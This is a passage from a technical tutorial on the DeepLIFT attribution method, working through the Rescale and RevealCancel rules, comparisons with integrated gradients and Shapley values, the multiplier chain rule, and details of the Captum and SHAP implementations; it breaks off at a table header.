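Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no set of input scores can both depend only on the local linear formula and account for the output. A linear formula in D inputs has D weights and a constant, and D scores can't represent all D + 1 numbers. DeepLIFT's scores account for the output but don't depend only on the local formula, which can lead to odd results. At (1.2, 0.8) the example network still computes x1 + 4·x2 + 2, so the output rises with x1, yet x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 2.4. Half of the rise in h1's total was below its threshold, which halves x1's credit through h1, and the effect of x1 through h2 exactly offsets the rest. The gradient is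 the better measure of what a small increase in x1 would do.

The main reply to the objection is that any statement of "how much" compares two things. Letzgus and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which one bidder offers 1,100, another offers 900, and the highest bid sets the price. Relative to a price of zero, the two bidders share the credit about equally. But if the seller would refuse anything below 1,000 and wants to know why the price is 1,100 rather than 1,000, only the first bidder contributed. Both answers are reasonable, even though the price is the same.

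Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method whose scores add up to an output relies on a reference, even if the reference is not stated. For f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input a score of 1/2 if the reference is (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0), it gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1.

Gradient×input uses zero without saying so. Koenen and Wright derive it from the standard straight-line approximation of a function, which estimates the output at zero as

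f(0) ≈ f(x) − Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ.

The gradient×input scores add up to an estimate of f(x) − f(0). In the example they add up to 7, which implies an output of 2 at zero, but the actual output there is 4. So gradient×input makes the same comparison as DeepLIFT with a zero reference, except that it estimates the reference output instead of computing it.

An input's zero point may also be arbitrary. If x1 is a measurement, someone could shift its scale so that every value goes up by 10. Changing the biases of h1 and h2 to −11 and −9 keeps every output the same, but the gradient×input score of x1 rises from 3 to 13 and the biases' share drops from 2 to −8. DeepLIFT's scores stay at 1.5 and 3.5 if the reference also moves, to (10, 0). Koenen and Wright list DeepLIFT among the methods whose scores such shifts can change, and DeepLIFT's scores do change here if the reference stays at (0, 0).

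DNA inputs allow a similar exchange between weights and biases. Four numbers encode each position, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for each of the other three. Subtracting the same amount from all four weights at a position and adding it to the bias does not change the output for any real sequence. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues used this to make the four weights at each position average zero. An all-zero reference then gives the same first-layer totals as an average over the four letters. The part of an output attributed to the bias therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent sets of weights and biases the network uses.

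In some applications, the user wants a comparison in the first place. Koenen and Wright explain a model of daily bicycle rentals with a version of DeepLIFT that averages over many references. On one cold day, the model predicts 2,994 rentals, and the scores sum to −1,416 because that prediction is 1,416 below the average prediction.

If the reference output is zero, the scores divide the output itself, which brings us back to the original question. For this reason, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the reference output is close to zero, and they say that most deep networks have such a reference. Hesse and colleagues make the reference output zero by removing the biases. In their networks, gradient×input and integrated gradients with a zero reference give identical scores.

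For a network that has biases, a reference output of zero doesn't determine how the total is divided between the inputs. Letzgus and colleagues point out that many inputs may produce the same reference value. The example network outputs 0 at both (0, −2) and (1, −1.5). With the first as the reference, DeepLIFT assigns 0 of the total of 9 to x1 and 9 to x2. With the second, it assigns them about 0.67 and 8.33. The biases still supply 4 at both references, and the output is 0 because the reference inputs supply −4.

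## Passing a difference through a nonlinearity: the Rescale and RevealCancel rules

The linear rule divides the change in a unit's total among the unit's inputs. The activation function can then alter the size of that change. In the example network, x1 and x2 contribute 3 and 1 to the change in h1's total, but h1's output rises by only 3. DeepLIFT needs a rule for dividing this 3 between x1 and x2, and Shrikumar and colleagues offer two, Rescale and RevealCancel.

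### The Rescale rule

An activation function has a single input, the total z, and a single output, a = f(z). All of the change in a must therefore come from the change in z. Dividing one by the other gives the multiplier, which is a contribution divided by the input difference that produced it:

m = Δa/Δz = (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰).

The Rescale rule multiplies every contribution to a neuron's total input by the same number, the secant slope of the activation function between the reference total and the actual total. The contributions therefore keep their proportions.

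For h1 the slope is 3/4. The contribution of x1 shrinks from 3 to 2.25, and that of x2 from 1 to 0.75. For h2 the total and the activation both rise by 1, so the slope is 1 and the contributions of 3 and −2 pass through unchanged. The output unit has weights of 2 and −1, which gives

x1: 2·2.25 − 3 = 1.5

x2: 2·0.75 + 2 = 3.5.

A ReLU can be on or off in each run, so its slope has four cases.

| Reference run | Actual run | Slope | Example |
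|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 | Total from 1 to 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | Total from −2 to −1 |
| Off | On | z / (z − z⁰) | Total from −1 to 3, slope 3/4 |
| On | Off | z⁰ / (z⁰ − z) | Total from 1 to −1, slope 1/2 |

When a ReLU switches between the runs, its slope is the fraction of the change that takes place above the threshold.

For smooth activation functions, the secant slope equals the derivative at some point between the two totals, so it can't exceed the function's steepest slope. This prevents the very large ratios that LRP can produce with sigmoids.

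If a unit's total is the same in both runs, the multiplier is 0/0. The secant slope approaches the derivative as the two totals approach each other, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative when the difference is close to zero. This matters because a total can stay the same while its inputs change. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1.5, the inputs contribute 3 and −3 to h2, so its total stays at 1. The derivative there is 1, so both contributions pass through unchanged, and the final scores are about 1.67 for x1 and 5.33 for x2.

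*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) extends the Rescale rule to chains of separate models, such as a credit score that feeds a bank's own model. Its method sets the ratio to zero when an intermediate value has not changed. If the hidden layer of the example were the output of one model and the input of another, this convention would discard the 3 and −3, and the scores would be about 4.67 and 2.33 instead of 1.67 and 5.33. Both pairs sum to 7, the correct difference. But at x2 = 1.49 or 1.51, where no ratio is 0/0, the scores are close to 1.67 and 5.33 under either convention, so using zero makes them jump at a single point.

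### Saturated units and thresholds

Shrikumar and colleagues use two small networks to show what the secant slope adds to the gradient. One of them is saturated, which means that its output has stopped responding to its inputs:

y = 1 − h, where h = ReLU(1 − i1 − i2).

The output equals i1 + i2 until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At i1 = i2 = 1, the gradient is zero for both inputs. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there. Gradient×input and one-at-a-time removal therefore both give each input a score of zero, although the two inputs together raised the output from 0 to 1.

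With a reference of (0, 0), h falls from 1 to 0 and y rises from 0 to 1, so the secant slope from h to y is −1. Shrikumar and colleagues contrast this −1 with a gradient of zero, but the derivative of y with respect to h is also −1. The zero arises one step earlier, in the ReLU that computes h. The total entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, where the ReLU is flat and its gradient is zero, but its secant slope between those two points is 1/2. Each input contributed −1 to that total, so each contributes −0.5 to h and 0.5 to y, and the scores sum to 1.

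The other network is the ReLU with a bias of −10 from the previous section, where the gradient×input score of x jumps at the threshold and the DeepLIFT score does not. Just past the threshold, at x = 10 + ε, the Rescale multiplier is ε/(10 + ε), and the score of x is

(10 + ε) · ε/(10 + ε) = ε,

which is the unit's whole output and shrinks to zero with ε.

The Rescale rule also has a problem with saturation when applied to a final sigmoid. Suppose the logit is x1 + x2 and both reference values are 0, so the reference output is 0.5. If x1 = 50 and x2 = 0, the output is almost exactly 1, and x1 gets all of the 0.5 increase. If x1 = x2 = 100, the output is again almost 1, but each input gets 0.25. The score of x1 has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the logit rather than the probability, which makes scores easier to compare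 between inputs.

### When Rescale equals integrated gradients

In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, Rescale and integrated gradients give exactly the same scores. As the inputs move along the straight line from α = 0 to α = 1, the total in hidden unit k also moves at a constant rate, because it is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

zₖ(α) = zₖ⁰ + α·Δzₖ.

Write vₖ for the weight from unit k to the output. At each point on the line, the derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ is Σₖ vₖ · f′(zₖ(α)) · wᵢₖ. The weights are constant, so averaging over the line only affects f′, and

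∫₀¹ f′(zₖ⁰ + α·Δzₖ) dα = (f(zₖ) − f(zₖ⁰)) / Δzₖ.

The right-hand side is the Rescale multiplier. Multiplying by the weights and by Δxᵢ then gives the same score in both methods.

In the example, the total in h1 is −1 + 4α. It is negative for the first quarter of the path and positive for the rest, so the average slope of the ReLU is 3/4. The total in h2 is 1 + α, which is positive throughout, so the average slope is 1.

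With more hidden layers the argument fails, because activations bend as they cross a threshold and the totals in the next layer no longer move at a constant rate. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that show the effect:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

The two networks compute the same function. Their inner parts differ only when x1 is below 1, where both networks output 0. Both output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0).

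| Method | Network | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | f or g | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rescale | f | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rescale | g | 2 | −1 |

In g, the outer ReLU's total is 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual input, so the ReLU's secant slope is 1, the same as if it had been on the whole way. Along the straight line from the reference to the actual input, however, x2 lowers this total from the start, while x1 has no effect until it passes 1. The total first falls to −1/3 and becomes positive only after the halfway point. The outer ReLU is therefore off for the first half of the line, but Rescale doesn't account for this because it uses only the two endpoints.

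Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious fault. They argue that an attribution should depend only on the function a network computes, which they call implementation invariance, since training could arrive at either set of weights for unimportant reasons. The fault arises, they say, because the chain rule holds for derivatives but not in general for slopes over finite steps. In a single chain of one-input functions, these slopes do multiply correctly because the intermediate differences cancel. The problem arises when a unit combines several inputs whose effects start or stop at different points between the reference and the actual input.

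How much this matters depends on the network. Ancona and colleagues describe Rescale as a one-step approximation to integrated gradients and found it a good one in most of their tests, especially for simple models. Sarpong and Commey more cautiously state that the two methods coincide in the limit of small input changes, for networks with only linear layers and monotone activation functions. That limit is a weak test, because the gradient multiplied by the input difference also approaches the same scores. With a single hidden layer, the two methods agree exactly however far the input is from the reference.

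### Where Rescale credits only one input

Shrikumar and colleagues' example of a misleading result is a network that computes the smaller of two positive numbers:

min(i1, i2) = i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2).

The network computes i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2). With i1 = 3, i2 = 1 and a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so the slope is 1. i1 therefore contributes 3 to the ReLU's output and i2 contributes −1. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i1, so i1's total contribution is 3 − 3 = 0 and i2's is 0 − (−1) = 1. When i1 is the smaller input, the ReLU outputs 0 and i1 gets all the credit, so Rescale always credits only the smaller input.

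The output would have been 0 if either input had stayed at 0, so Shrikumar and colleagues argue that both are relevant. In their view, Rescale does not reflect that i2 can lower the ReLU's output only because i1 has raised it. In a DNA network, a minimum might represent a requirement that two patterns occur together, and a biologist would want to see both.

Integrated gradients gives the same one-sided answer, as it must with one hidden layer. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the minimum at (1, 3) and call the smaller input the "critical variable". They also consider a method that gives each input half the credit, and find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. The one-sided answer has a reasonable interpretation, since raising or slightly lowering the larger input at (1, 3) would not change the minimum.

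### The RevealCancel rule

RevealCancel treats the increases and decreases in a unit's total separately. Let Δz⁺ be the sum of all the positive contributions to the total and Δz⁻ the sum of all the negative ones. The rule asks how much each would change the activation if it came first and if it came second, and takes the average:

Δa⁺ = ½·[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½·[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

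Δa⁻ = ½·[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½·[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)].

Adding the two lines cancels the terms f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) and f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) and leaves f(z) − f(z⁰) = Δa, so the rule preserves summation-to-delta. Each side has its own multiplier, Δa⁺/Δz⁺ or Δa⁻/Δz⁻, and the rule divides that side's credit among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

For the minimum of i1 = 3 and i2 = 1, the ReLU's input has a reference total of 0, an increase of 3 from i1 and a decrease of 1 from i2. The increase raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, which averages 2.5. The decrease has no effect if it comes first, since the ReLU's output is already zero, and lowers the output by 1 if it comes second, which averages −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i1, so i1 gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and i2 gets −(−0.5) = 0.5. In general, each input gets half of the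 minimum, whichever input is smaller.

The same calculation changes the credit at h2 in the example network. Its reference total is 1, x1 contributes 3 and x2 contributes −2.

| Order | Total in h2 | Activation h2 | Effect of x1 | Effect of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 1, 4, 2 | 1, 4, 2 | 3 | −2 |
| x2 first | 1, −1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | | | 2.5 | −1.5 |

If x2 changes first, it pushes the total below zero, and the ReLU cuts off half of x2's effect. Rescale uses only the endpoints, where h2 is on, so it passes on the full 3 and −2.

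At h1 both contributions are positive, so there is no decrease to separate out, and RevealCancel gives the same 2.25 and 0.75 as Rescale. The final scores are 2·2.25 − 2.5 = 2 for x1 and 2·0.75 + 1.5 = 3 for x2.

In deeper networks, DeepLIFT separately passes on the positive and negative parts of an activation's difference from its reference, so it needs a rule for when they cancel. The activation then equals its reference value, and a multiplier of zero in the next layer would keep the sums correct but assign no importance to either part. Shrikumar and colleagues instead count half of each part towards the increase in the next total and half towards the decrease.

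### When RevealCancel spreads noise

Consider a ReLU unit whose total input rises from −2 to −1 through an increase of 3 and a decrease of 2. The unit outputs 0 in both runs, so Rescale assigns no contribution to its inputs through this unit. RevealCancel also considers the case without the decrease, where the total would have been 1 and the unit would have been on. It therefore assigns a contribution of 0.5 to the increase and −0.5 to the decrease.

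Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to assign no contribution to changes below the threshold if those changes are only noise. Their example is the early layers of a DNA network, where a convolutional unit may detect a short pattern. If the unit does not fire, its input may be a few letters that match the pattern by chance, and RevealCancel can give those letters nonzero scores.

The formula treats this case the same way as the useful one. In the minimum network with i1 = 1 and i2 = 3, the ReLU is also off in both runs, and RevealCancel passes on the same contributions of 0.5 and −0.5, which give each input half of the credit. Whether such contributions reflect a hidden dependency or noise depends on what the unit detects, so the user has to choose a rule for each layer. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) reports that by version 0.6.6 the DeepLIFT software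 had adopted a compromise, using Rescale on convolutional layers and RevealCancel on fully connected ones. Shrikumar and colleagues found that this combination reduced noise on DNA, but that replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made results worse on handwritten digits.

### Three exact ways to divide the same 5

RevealCancel's averaging comes from the Shapley value, a method from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley for sharing credit among the players of a cooperative game. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. RevealCancel treats the increase and the decrease at one activation function as two players. One can also treat the inputs of the whole network as players, where an input joins by moving from its reference value to its actual value.

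The example network outputs 4 at (0, 0), 5 at (3, 0), 5 at (0, 1) and 9 at (3, 1). Whichever of x1 and x2 changes first adds 1 to the output, and the other then adds 4, so both Shapley values are 2.5.

The network's output is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, so we can compare the three methods at each hidden unit separately.

| Method | Rise of 3 in h1: x1 and x2 | Rise of 1 in h2: x1 and x2 | Final scores of x1 and x2 |
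|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 2.25 and 0.75 | 3 and −2 | 1.5 and 3.5 |
| RevealCancel | 2.25 and 0.75 | 2.5 and −1.5 | 2 and 3 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and −1.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

RevealCancel matches the Shapley value at h2, where the increase and the decrease each consist of a single input. It differs at h1, where x1 and x2 both belong to the increase and share its credit in proportion. This split does not reflect that x1 alone would raise h1 to 2, while x2 alone would only bring the total up to the threshold and leave h1 at 0.

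Chen and colleagues describe both of DeepLIFT's rules as approximations of this kind. Their general scheme sorts a unit's inputs into groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions. Rescale uses one group, while RevealCancel uses two, one for positive contributions and one for negative. Using more groups would bring the result closer to the Shapley value at that unit, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

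Every row of the table sums to 5, but x2 matters more than twice as much as x1 under Rescale, and the two matter equally under the Shapley value. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, point out that one number can be divided among several inputs in infinitely many ways. They trace the difficulty to interactions, which are effects that arise only when inputs change together. Here, each input raises the output by 1 on its own, and the remaining 3 appears only when both change. Of this 3, Rescale assigns 0.5 to x1, RevealCancel assigns it 1 and the Shapley value assigns it 1.5. Deng and colleagues require an interaction to be divided only among the inputs involved in it, but that allows any split between x1 and x2.

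The choice can also be seen as a choice of path from the reference to the input. Sarpong and Commey note that adding up the gradient along any smooth path between them gives the same total, but the path determines how that total is divided between the inputs. Changing x1 first and then x2 gives scores of 1 and 4, and the opposite order gives 4 and 1. The straight line gives the Rescale scores, 1.5 and 3.5, and averaging the scores from the two orders gives the Shapley values.

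Exactness ensures that no credit is lost or invented, but it doesn't determine how to split the credit, which takes further requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that the Shapley value is the only split with three properties. The first two are that the scores add up correctly and that an absent input gets zero. The third, which they call consistency, is that an input's score doesn't fall when the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs.

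Rescale violates consistency. The networks f and g compute the same function, so an input adds the same amount in both, whatever the other input does. Yet replacing g with f lowers the Rescale score of x1 from 2 to 1.5. Consistency does not settle which split a user should want, because it concerns switching inputs between two values, and a user may care about a gradual change instead. A DNA letter is either present or not, unlike a pixel, which can be half as bright, and this is arguably a reason to prefer the Shapley value for DNA.

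### DeepLIFT as a fast approximation to Shapley values

The Shapley value needs the network's output for every combination of present and absent inputs:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of inputs that exclude i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. Two inputs have four combinations, but the 200 positions of the artificial DNA sequences have 2²⁰⁰, far too many to compute. DeepLIFT needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

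Lundberg and Lee proposed treating DeepLIFT as a fast way to estimate Shapley values. Their SHAP values (for "Shapley additive explanations") define v(S) as the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. DeepLIFT can approximate this average under two assumptions. If the inputs are independent, the known ones carry no information about the rest, so v(S) can average over the overall distribution of the missing inputs. If the model is also linear, its average output equals its output at the average input. The missing inputs can then be set to their average values, which serve as DeepLIFT's reference.

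Deep SHAP, an adaptation of DeepLIFT, computes Shapley values for small network components and combines them backward through the network using DeepLIFT's multipliers. For an activation function with one input, the Shapley value is the function's change in output, so the multiplier is the secant slope that Rescale uses.

Because real networks are not linear, replacing many reference inputs with their average can give the wrong comparison. Suppose that a model is a single ReLU, the input is 2, and the two reference values are −2 and 2. Their average is 0, which gives the input a score of 2. Comparing the input with each reference separately gives scores of 2 and 0, which average to 1. The second answer is the correct Shapley value, because the average output over the two references is 1, not 0. Chen and colleagues prove in general that the Shapley value for a set of references is the average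 of the Shapley values for each one. Their version therefore runs DeepLIFT once per reference and averages the scores. The software package shap now does this too, according to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025).

Chen and colleagues also deliberately treat the inputs as independent, because otherwise an input that the model never uses could receive credit for being correlated with one that it does use. As a result, v(S) mixes values from two examples, which can produce combinations unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such combinations could distort Shapley values. DeepLIFT never runs the network on mixed inputs, but the Shapley values it approximates are defined using them.

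Averaging over references does not remove the error caused by nonlinearity. With the single reference (0, 0), Rescale assigns contributions of 1.5 and 3.5 to the example's inputs, whose Shapley values are both 2.5, and such errors are not guaranteed to cancel across references. Chen and colleagues' method is generally biased, which they accept in exchange for speed, but they prove that it is exact if every model in the chain is linear.

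The error in a large network has been hard to measure because the correct values were infeasible to compute. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) provides the first algorithm that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the Shapley values of neural networks. It sorts the combinations of inputs into groups and bounds how much the chosen input could add within each group. If the bounds are too wide, it splits a group by whether another input is present. In the example, x1 adds between 1 and 4 over all combinations. Splitting them by whether x2 is present gives exactly 1 in one group and exactly 4 in the other, so the Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The method handles far more combinations than earlier exact methods, though its worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of inputs.

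Boetius and colleagues warn that estimators such as DeepSHAP can be inaccurate when a model is highly nonlinear or its inputs interact strongly. Chen and colleagues recommend their own version for debugging models and finding patterns to study further. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest letting a method with stronger guarantees run to completion or using a model that people can interpret directly.

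## One backward pass: multipliers, the chain rule and the proof of exactness

The linear rule and the Rescale rule each divide a change among the immediate inputs of one operation. A network applies many operations in sequence, so DeepLIFT also needs a way to carry credit from the output back through all of them.

### The chain rule for multipliers

DeepLIFT passes multipliers backward, as ordinary backpropagation passes derivatives. A unit x has a multiplier for any later unit t, not only for the next operation:

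m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx.

For a weighted sum this is the weight, and for an activation function under the Rescale rule it is the secant slope.

In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues began with a rule about contributions. If x feeds several units y, it inherits part of each y's contribution to t, in proportion to how much of y's change came from x:

C(x→t) = Σ_y [C(x→y) / Δy] · C(y→t).

This form divides by Δy, which can be zero or close to it. Writing C(y→t) as m(y→t)·Δy makes Δy cancel, and dividing both sides by Δx then gives the chain rule for multipliers:

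m(x→t) = Σ_y m(x→y) · m(y→t).

Over several layers, the chain rule multiplies the weights and slopes along each path from an input to the output, then adds the products. In the example network, x1 reaches the output through h1, with a product of 1 · 3/4 · 2 = 1.5, and through h2, with a product of 1 · 1 · (−1) = −1. Its multiplier is therefore 0.5.

In DeepLIFT the chain rule is a definition, not a theorem as it is in calculus. Secant slopes don't generally combine this way, so 0.5 need not be a slope you could measure by changing x1 alone. For example, moving x1 from 0 to 3 with x2 held at 1 raises the output by 4, a slope of 4/3. Shrikumar and colleagues claim that the definition is consistent with summation-to-delta.

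### Why the contributions add up

The proof needs two conditions. First, each operation must conserve its own difference. If y has inputs x1, …, xn, then

m1·Δx1 + … + mn·Δxn = Δy.

The linear rule satisfies this because Δz is the sum of the terms wᵢ·Δxᵢ. The Rescale rule satisfies it because (Δa/Δz)·Δz = Δa. If Δz is zero, then Δa is zero too, so any finite multiplier satisfies it.

Second, a unit that feeds several others must add up the multipliers that come back from all of them. Kakati and Puhan call these other units its consumers.

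Now write Mₖ for the multiplier from unit k to the output t. The claim is that Σₖ Mₖ·Δaₖ = Δt in every layer. It is true at the output, where the multiplier is 1 and the sum is just Δt. Suppose that it is true of some layer, with units k. A unit i in the layer below has Mᵢ = Σₖ mᵢₖ·Mₖ by the second condition, so

Σᵢ Mᵢ·Δaᵢ = Σᵢ Σₖ mᵢₖ·Mₖ·Δaᵢ = Σₖ Mₖ · (Σᵢ mᵢₖ·Δaᵢ) = Σₖ Mₖ·Δaₖ = Δt.

The middle step only reorders the sum, and the bracket equals Δaₖ by the first condition. Repeating the argument down to the inputs gives Σᵢ Mᵢ·Δxᵢ = Δt, which is the summation-to-delta property.

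The proof still works for the many networks with connections that skip layers, if the backward pass processes all of a unit's consumers before the unit itself. The network for the minimum, i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2), has such a connection, since i1 feeds both the ReLU and the output. At (3, 1), the direct path gives i1 a multiplier of 1 and the path through the ReLU gives it −1, for a total of 0. The multiplier of i2 is 1, so the contributions are 0 and 1, which sum to the minimum. Omitting the direct path would give i1 a contribution of −3 and change the sum to −2.

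Omitting a path can cause an error just as serious in a large network. When Kakati and Puhan kept only some of the paths that lead back to a shared quantity in the smaller VMamba model, the scores summed to between 0.03 and 2.44 times the correct difference, depending on which paths they kept.

The same proof covers RevealCancel, which assigns separate multipliers to the positive and negative parts of each unit's change. The contributions to each part sum to that part's change.

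The argument works for any rule whose parts add up, so it gives no reason to prefer one such rule to another.

### The algorithm

With the Rescale rule, the whole method takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the actual input. Store the total and the activation at every activation function.
2. Run the network on the reference input and store the same values.
3. Give the output of interest a multiplier of 1 and pass multipliers backward. At a weighted sum, multiply by the weight. At an activation function, multiply by the secant slope between the two stored totals, or by the derivative if the totals are nearly equal. Where paths meet, add the multipliers.
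4. Multiply each input's multiplier by that input's difference from the reference.

For the example network, with an input of (3, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), the backward pass gives the following numbers.

| Quantity | Difference from reference | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output y | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Activation h1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Activation h2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total in h1 | 4 | 2 · 3/4 = 1.5 | 6 |
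| Total in h2 | 1 | −1 · 1 = −1 | −1 |
| Input x1 | 3 | 1.5 · 1 − 1 · 1 = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Input x2 | 1 | 1.5 · 1 − 1 · (−2) = 3.5 | 3.5 |

The contributions sum to 5 at each stage: the output, the two activations, the two totals and the two inputs. The same backward pass also gives each hidden unit's contribution.

The gradient at (3, 1) is 1 for x1 and 4 for x2. Each multiplier is 0.5 lower than the corresponding derivative because the secant slope of h1 is 3/4, while its derivative is 1.

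### What the single pass saves

DeepLIFT needs three passes regardless of the number of inputs, while changing inputs one at a time takes more passes as the number of inputs grows. For a DNA sequence of 200 letters, trying the three other letters at each position takes 600 passes. Blanking out each pixel of a 224 by 224 image in turn takes 50,176. Kakati and Puhan timed one forward pass of the smaller VMamba at 0.012 seconds, so at that speed the 50,176 passes would take about ten minutes per image.

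The saving over integrated gradients is smaller. Integrated gradients usually takes 20 to 300 gradient computations to bring the integral to within 5%, but Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues got comparable results with 5 and 10 intervals, so a few steps are enough for some networks.

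With too few steps, the scores don't sum to the change in output. In the example, the total in h1 passes zero a quarter of the way along the path. If the sum uses ten evenly spaced points, the total is positive at eight of them, so the estimated slope of h1 is 0.8 instead of 0.75. The scores are then 1.8 and 3.6, which sum to 5.4. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check what the scores sum to and add steps if it is off. DeepLIFT needs no steps, because one division gives the secant slope, which is each activation function's exact average slope.

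A method that uses fewer passes can still take longer. On the smaller VMamba, MambaLIFT with one reference took 2.17 seconds per image, while integrated gradients with 30 steps took 0.19 seconds. Kakati and Puhan attribute this mainly to their use of higher-precision arithmetic and to the separate backward pass for each reference. With four references, MambaLIFT took 8.66 seconds when the references were run one after another and 3.17 seconds when they were run together.

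### Backpropagation with different slopes

The chain rule for multipliers has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives. In a weighted sum, the multiplier and the derivative for each input both equal that input's weight, so the backward passes for multipliers and derivatives differ only at the activation functions. Ancona and colleagues used this to prove that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation with each activation function's derivative replaced by its secant slope, followed by multiplication by Δx. They proved a corresponding result for basic LRP, which replaces the derivative with f(z)/z.

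The result matters mostly to programmers, because every major deep learning framework computes derivatives automatically and lets the user override the derivative of a chosen operation without changing the network. Ancona and colleagues' override for LRP is a five-line function in TensorFlow.

Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, implements this version. It appends the reference to the actual input as a second example in the same batch, so one call to the network performs both forward passes. At each activation function it stores the totals and the activations. It has to copy the totals before the function runs because some ReLUs overwrite their input to save memory. In the backward pass it splits the stored values into their actual and reference halves and replaces the usual derivative with Δa/Δz, except where Δz is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰, a threshold the user can change. Finally,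 it multiplies the multipliers by the input differences, although users can switch this off to see the multipliers alone. Captum offers only the Rescale rule.

To average over several references, Captum's DeepLiftShap pairs every input with every reference, so ten inputs and twenty references make 200 pairs.

### When the software misses an operation

Replacing derivatives works only where the software recognises that an operation is nonlinear. Programs usually keep a list of the operations to override, according to *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, from the documentation of tangermeme, a toolkit for DNA models. If a nonlinear layer is missing from the list, the program uses its ordinary derivative and the scores are wrong. Users often don't know that the list exists.

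Suppose the example network used a custom ReLU that was not on the list. The backward pass would return the gradient, 1 and 4, and the scores would be 3 and 4. These sum to 7, but the outputs differ by 5. Captum reports this gap of 2, called the convergence delta, only if the user asks for it. SHAP has a similar option, check_additivity, which is on by default.

The check can miss the problem on a particular input, so it makes sense to run it on many inputs. If only h2 were home-made, for example, the scores at (3, 1) would still be correct, because h2 is on in both runs and so its derivative equals its secant slope.

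For a long time Captum could override only modules, the layers stored as named objects in a PyTorch program. It could not override activation functions that the program called directly, and its guidance to users listed DeepLIFT among the methods that have trouble with such calls. Newer code intercepts many of these calls, including ReLU, the exponential and softmax, as well as products of two changing quantities. But the activation function SiLU, which VMamba uses, is on neither of Captum's lists, and Captum still cannot override the operations inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers.

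Reusing a module makes Captum stop with an error. Programmers often apply one ReLU after several layers, which is normally harmless because a ReLU has no weights. But Captum stores the totals and activations on the module itself, so the second use overwrites the values from the first. Captum deletes the stored values once the backward pass has used them, so they are missing when the pass reaches the module again. Defining a separate ReLU for each layer solves this.

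### Which output to explain

Step 3 starts from one output, usually the logit for a classifier, because a final sigmoid can halve an input's score even as the input's contribution to the logit doubles. tangermeme's *deep lift shap* function assumes that the network returns logits. Captum explains whatever the network returns, so a user whose network ends in a softmax has to remove it first to explain the logits. Sundararajan and colleagues instead explained probabilities in their translation network.

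A single logit can mislead when there are several classes. The softmax turns the logits y1, …, yn into probabilities

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / (exp(y1) + … + exp(yn)),

and adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were. An input that adds 4 to every logit has no effect on the classification, yet its score for each class is 4. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract an input's average contribution over all the classes. Contributions of 5, 4 and 3 to three classes become 1, 0 and −1, while contributions of 4, 4 and 4 all become 0.

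For a choice between two classes, the natural target is the difference between their logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. To find the pixels that make an image look like an 8 and not a 3, one can subtract each pixel's score for 3 from its score for 8. A single backward pass that starts with 1 at the logit for 8 and −1 at the logit for 3 gives the same result, because the multipliers of the individual operations are fixed after the two forward passes.

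### Checking exactness in a large network

The proof guarantees exact sums in ideal arithmetic. But programs can contain mistakes and computers round numbers, so Kakati and Puhan audited MambaLIFT on both sizes of VMamba. They reran the networks with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones and stored every intermediate state. They compared the sum of multiplier times difference with its correct value at many points between operations, which they call interfaces.

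| Model | Interfaces checked | Largest relative error |
|---|---|---|
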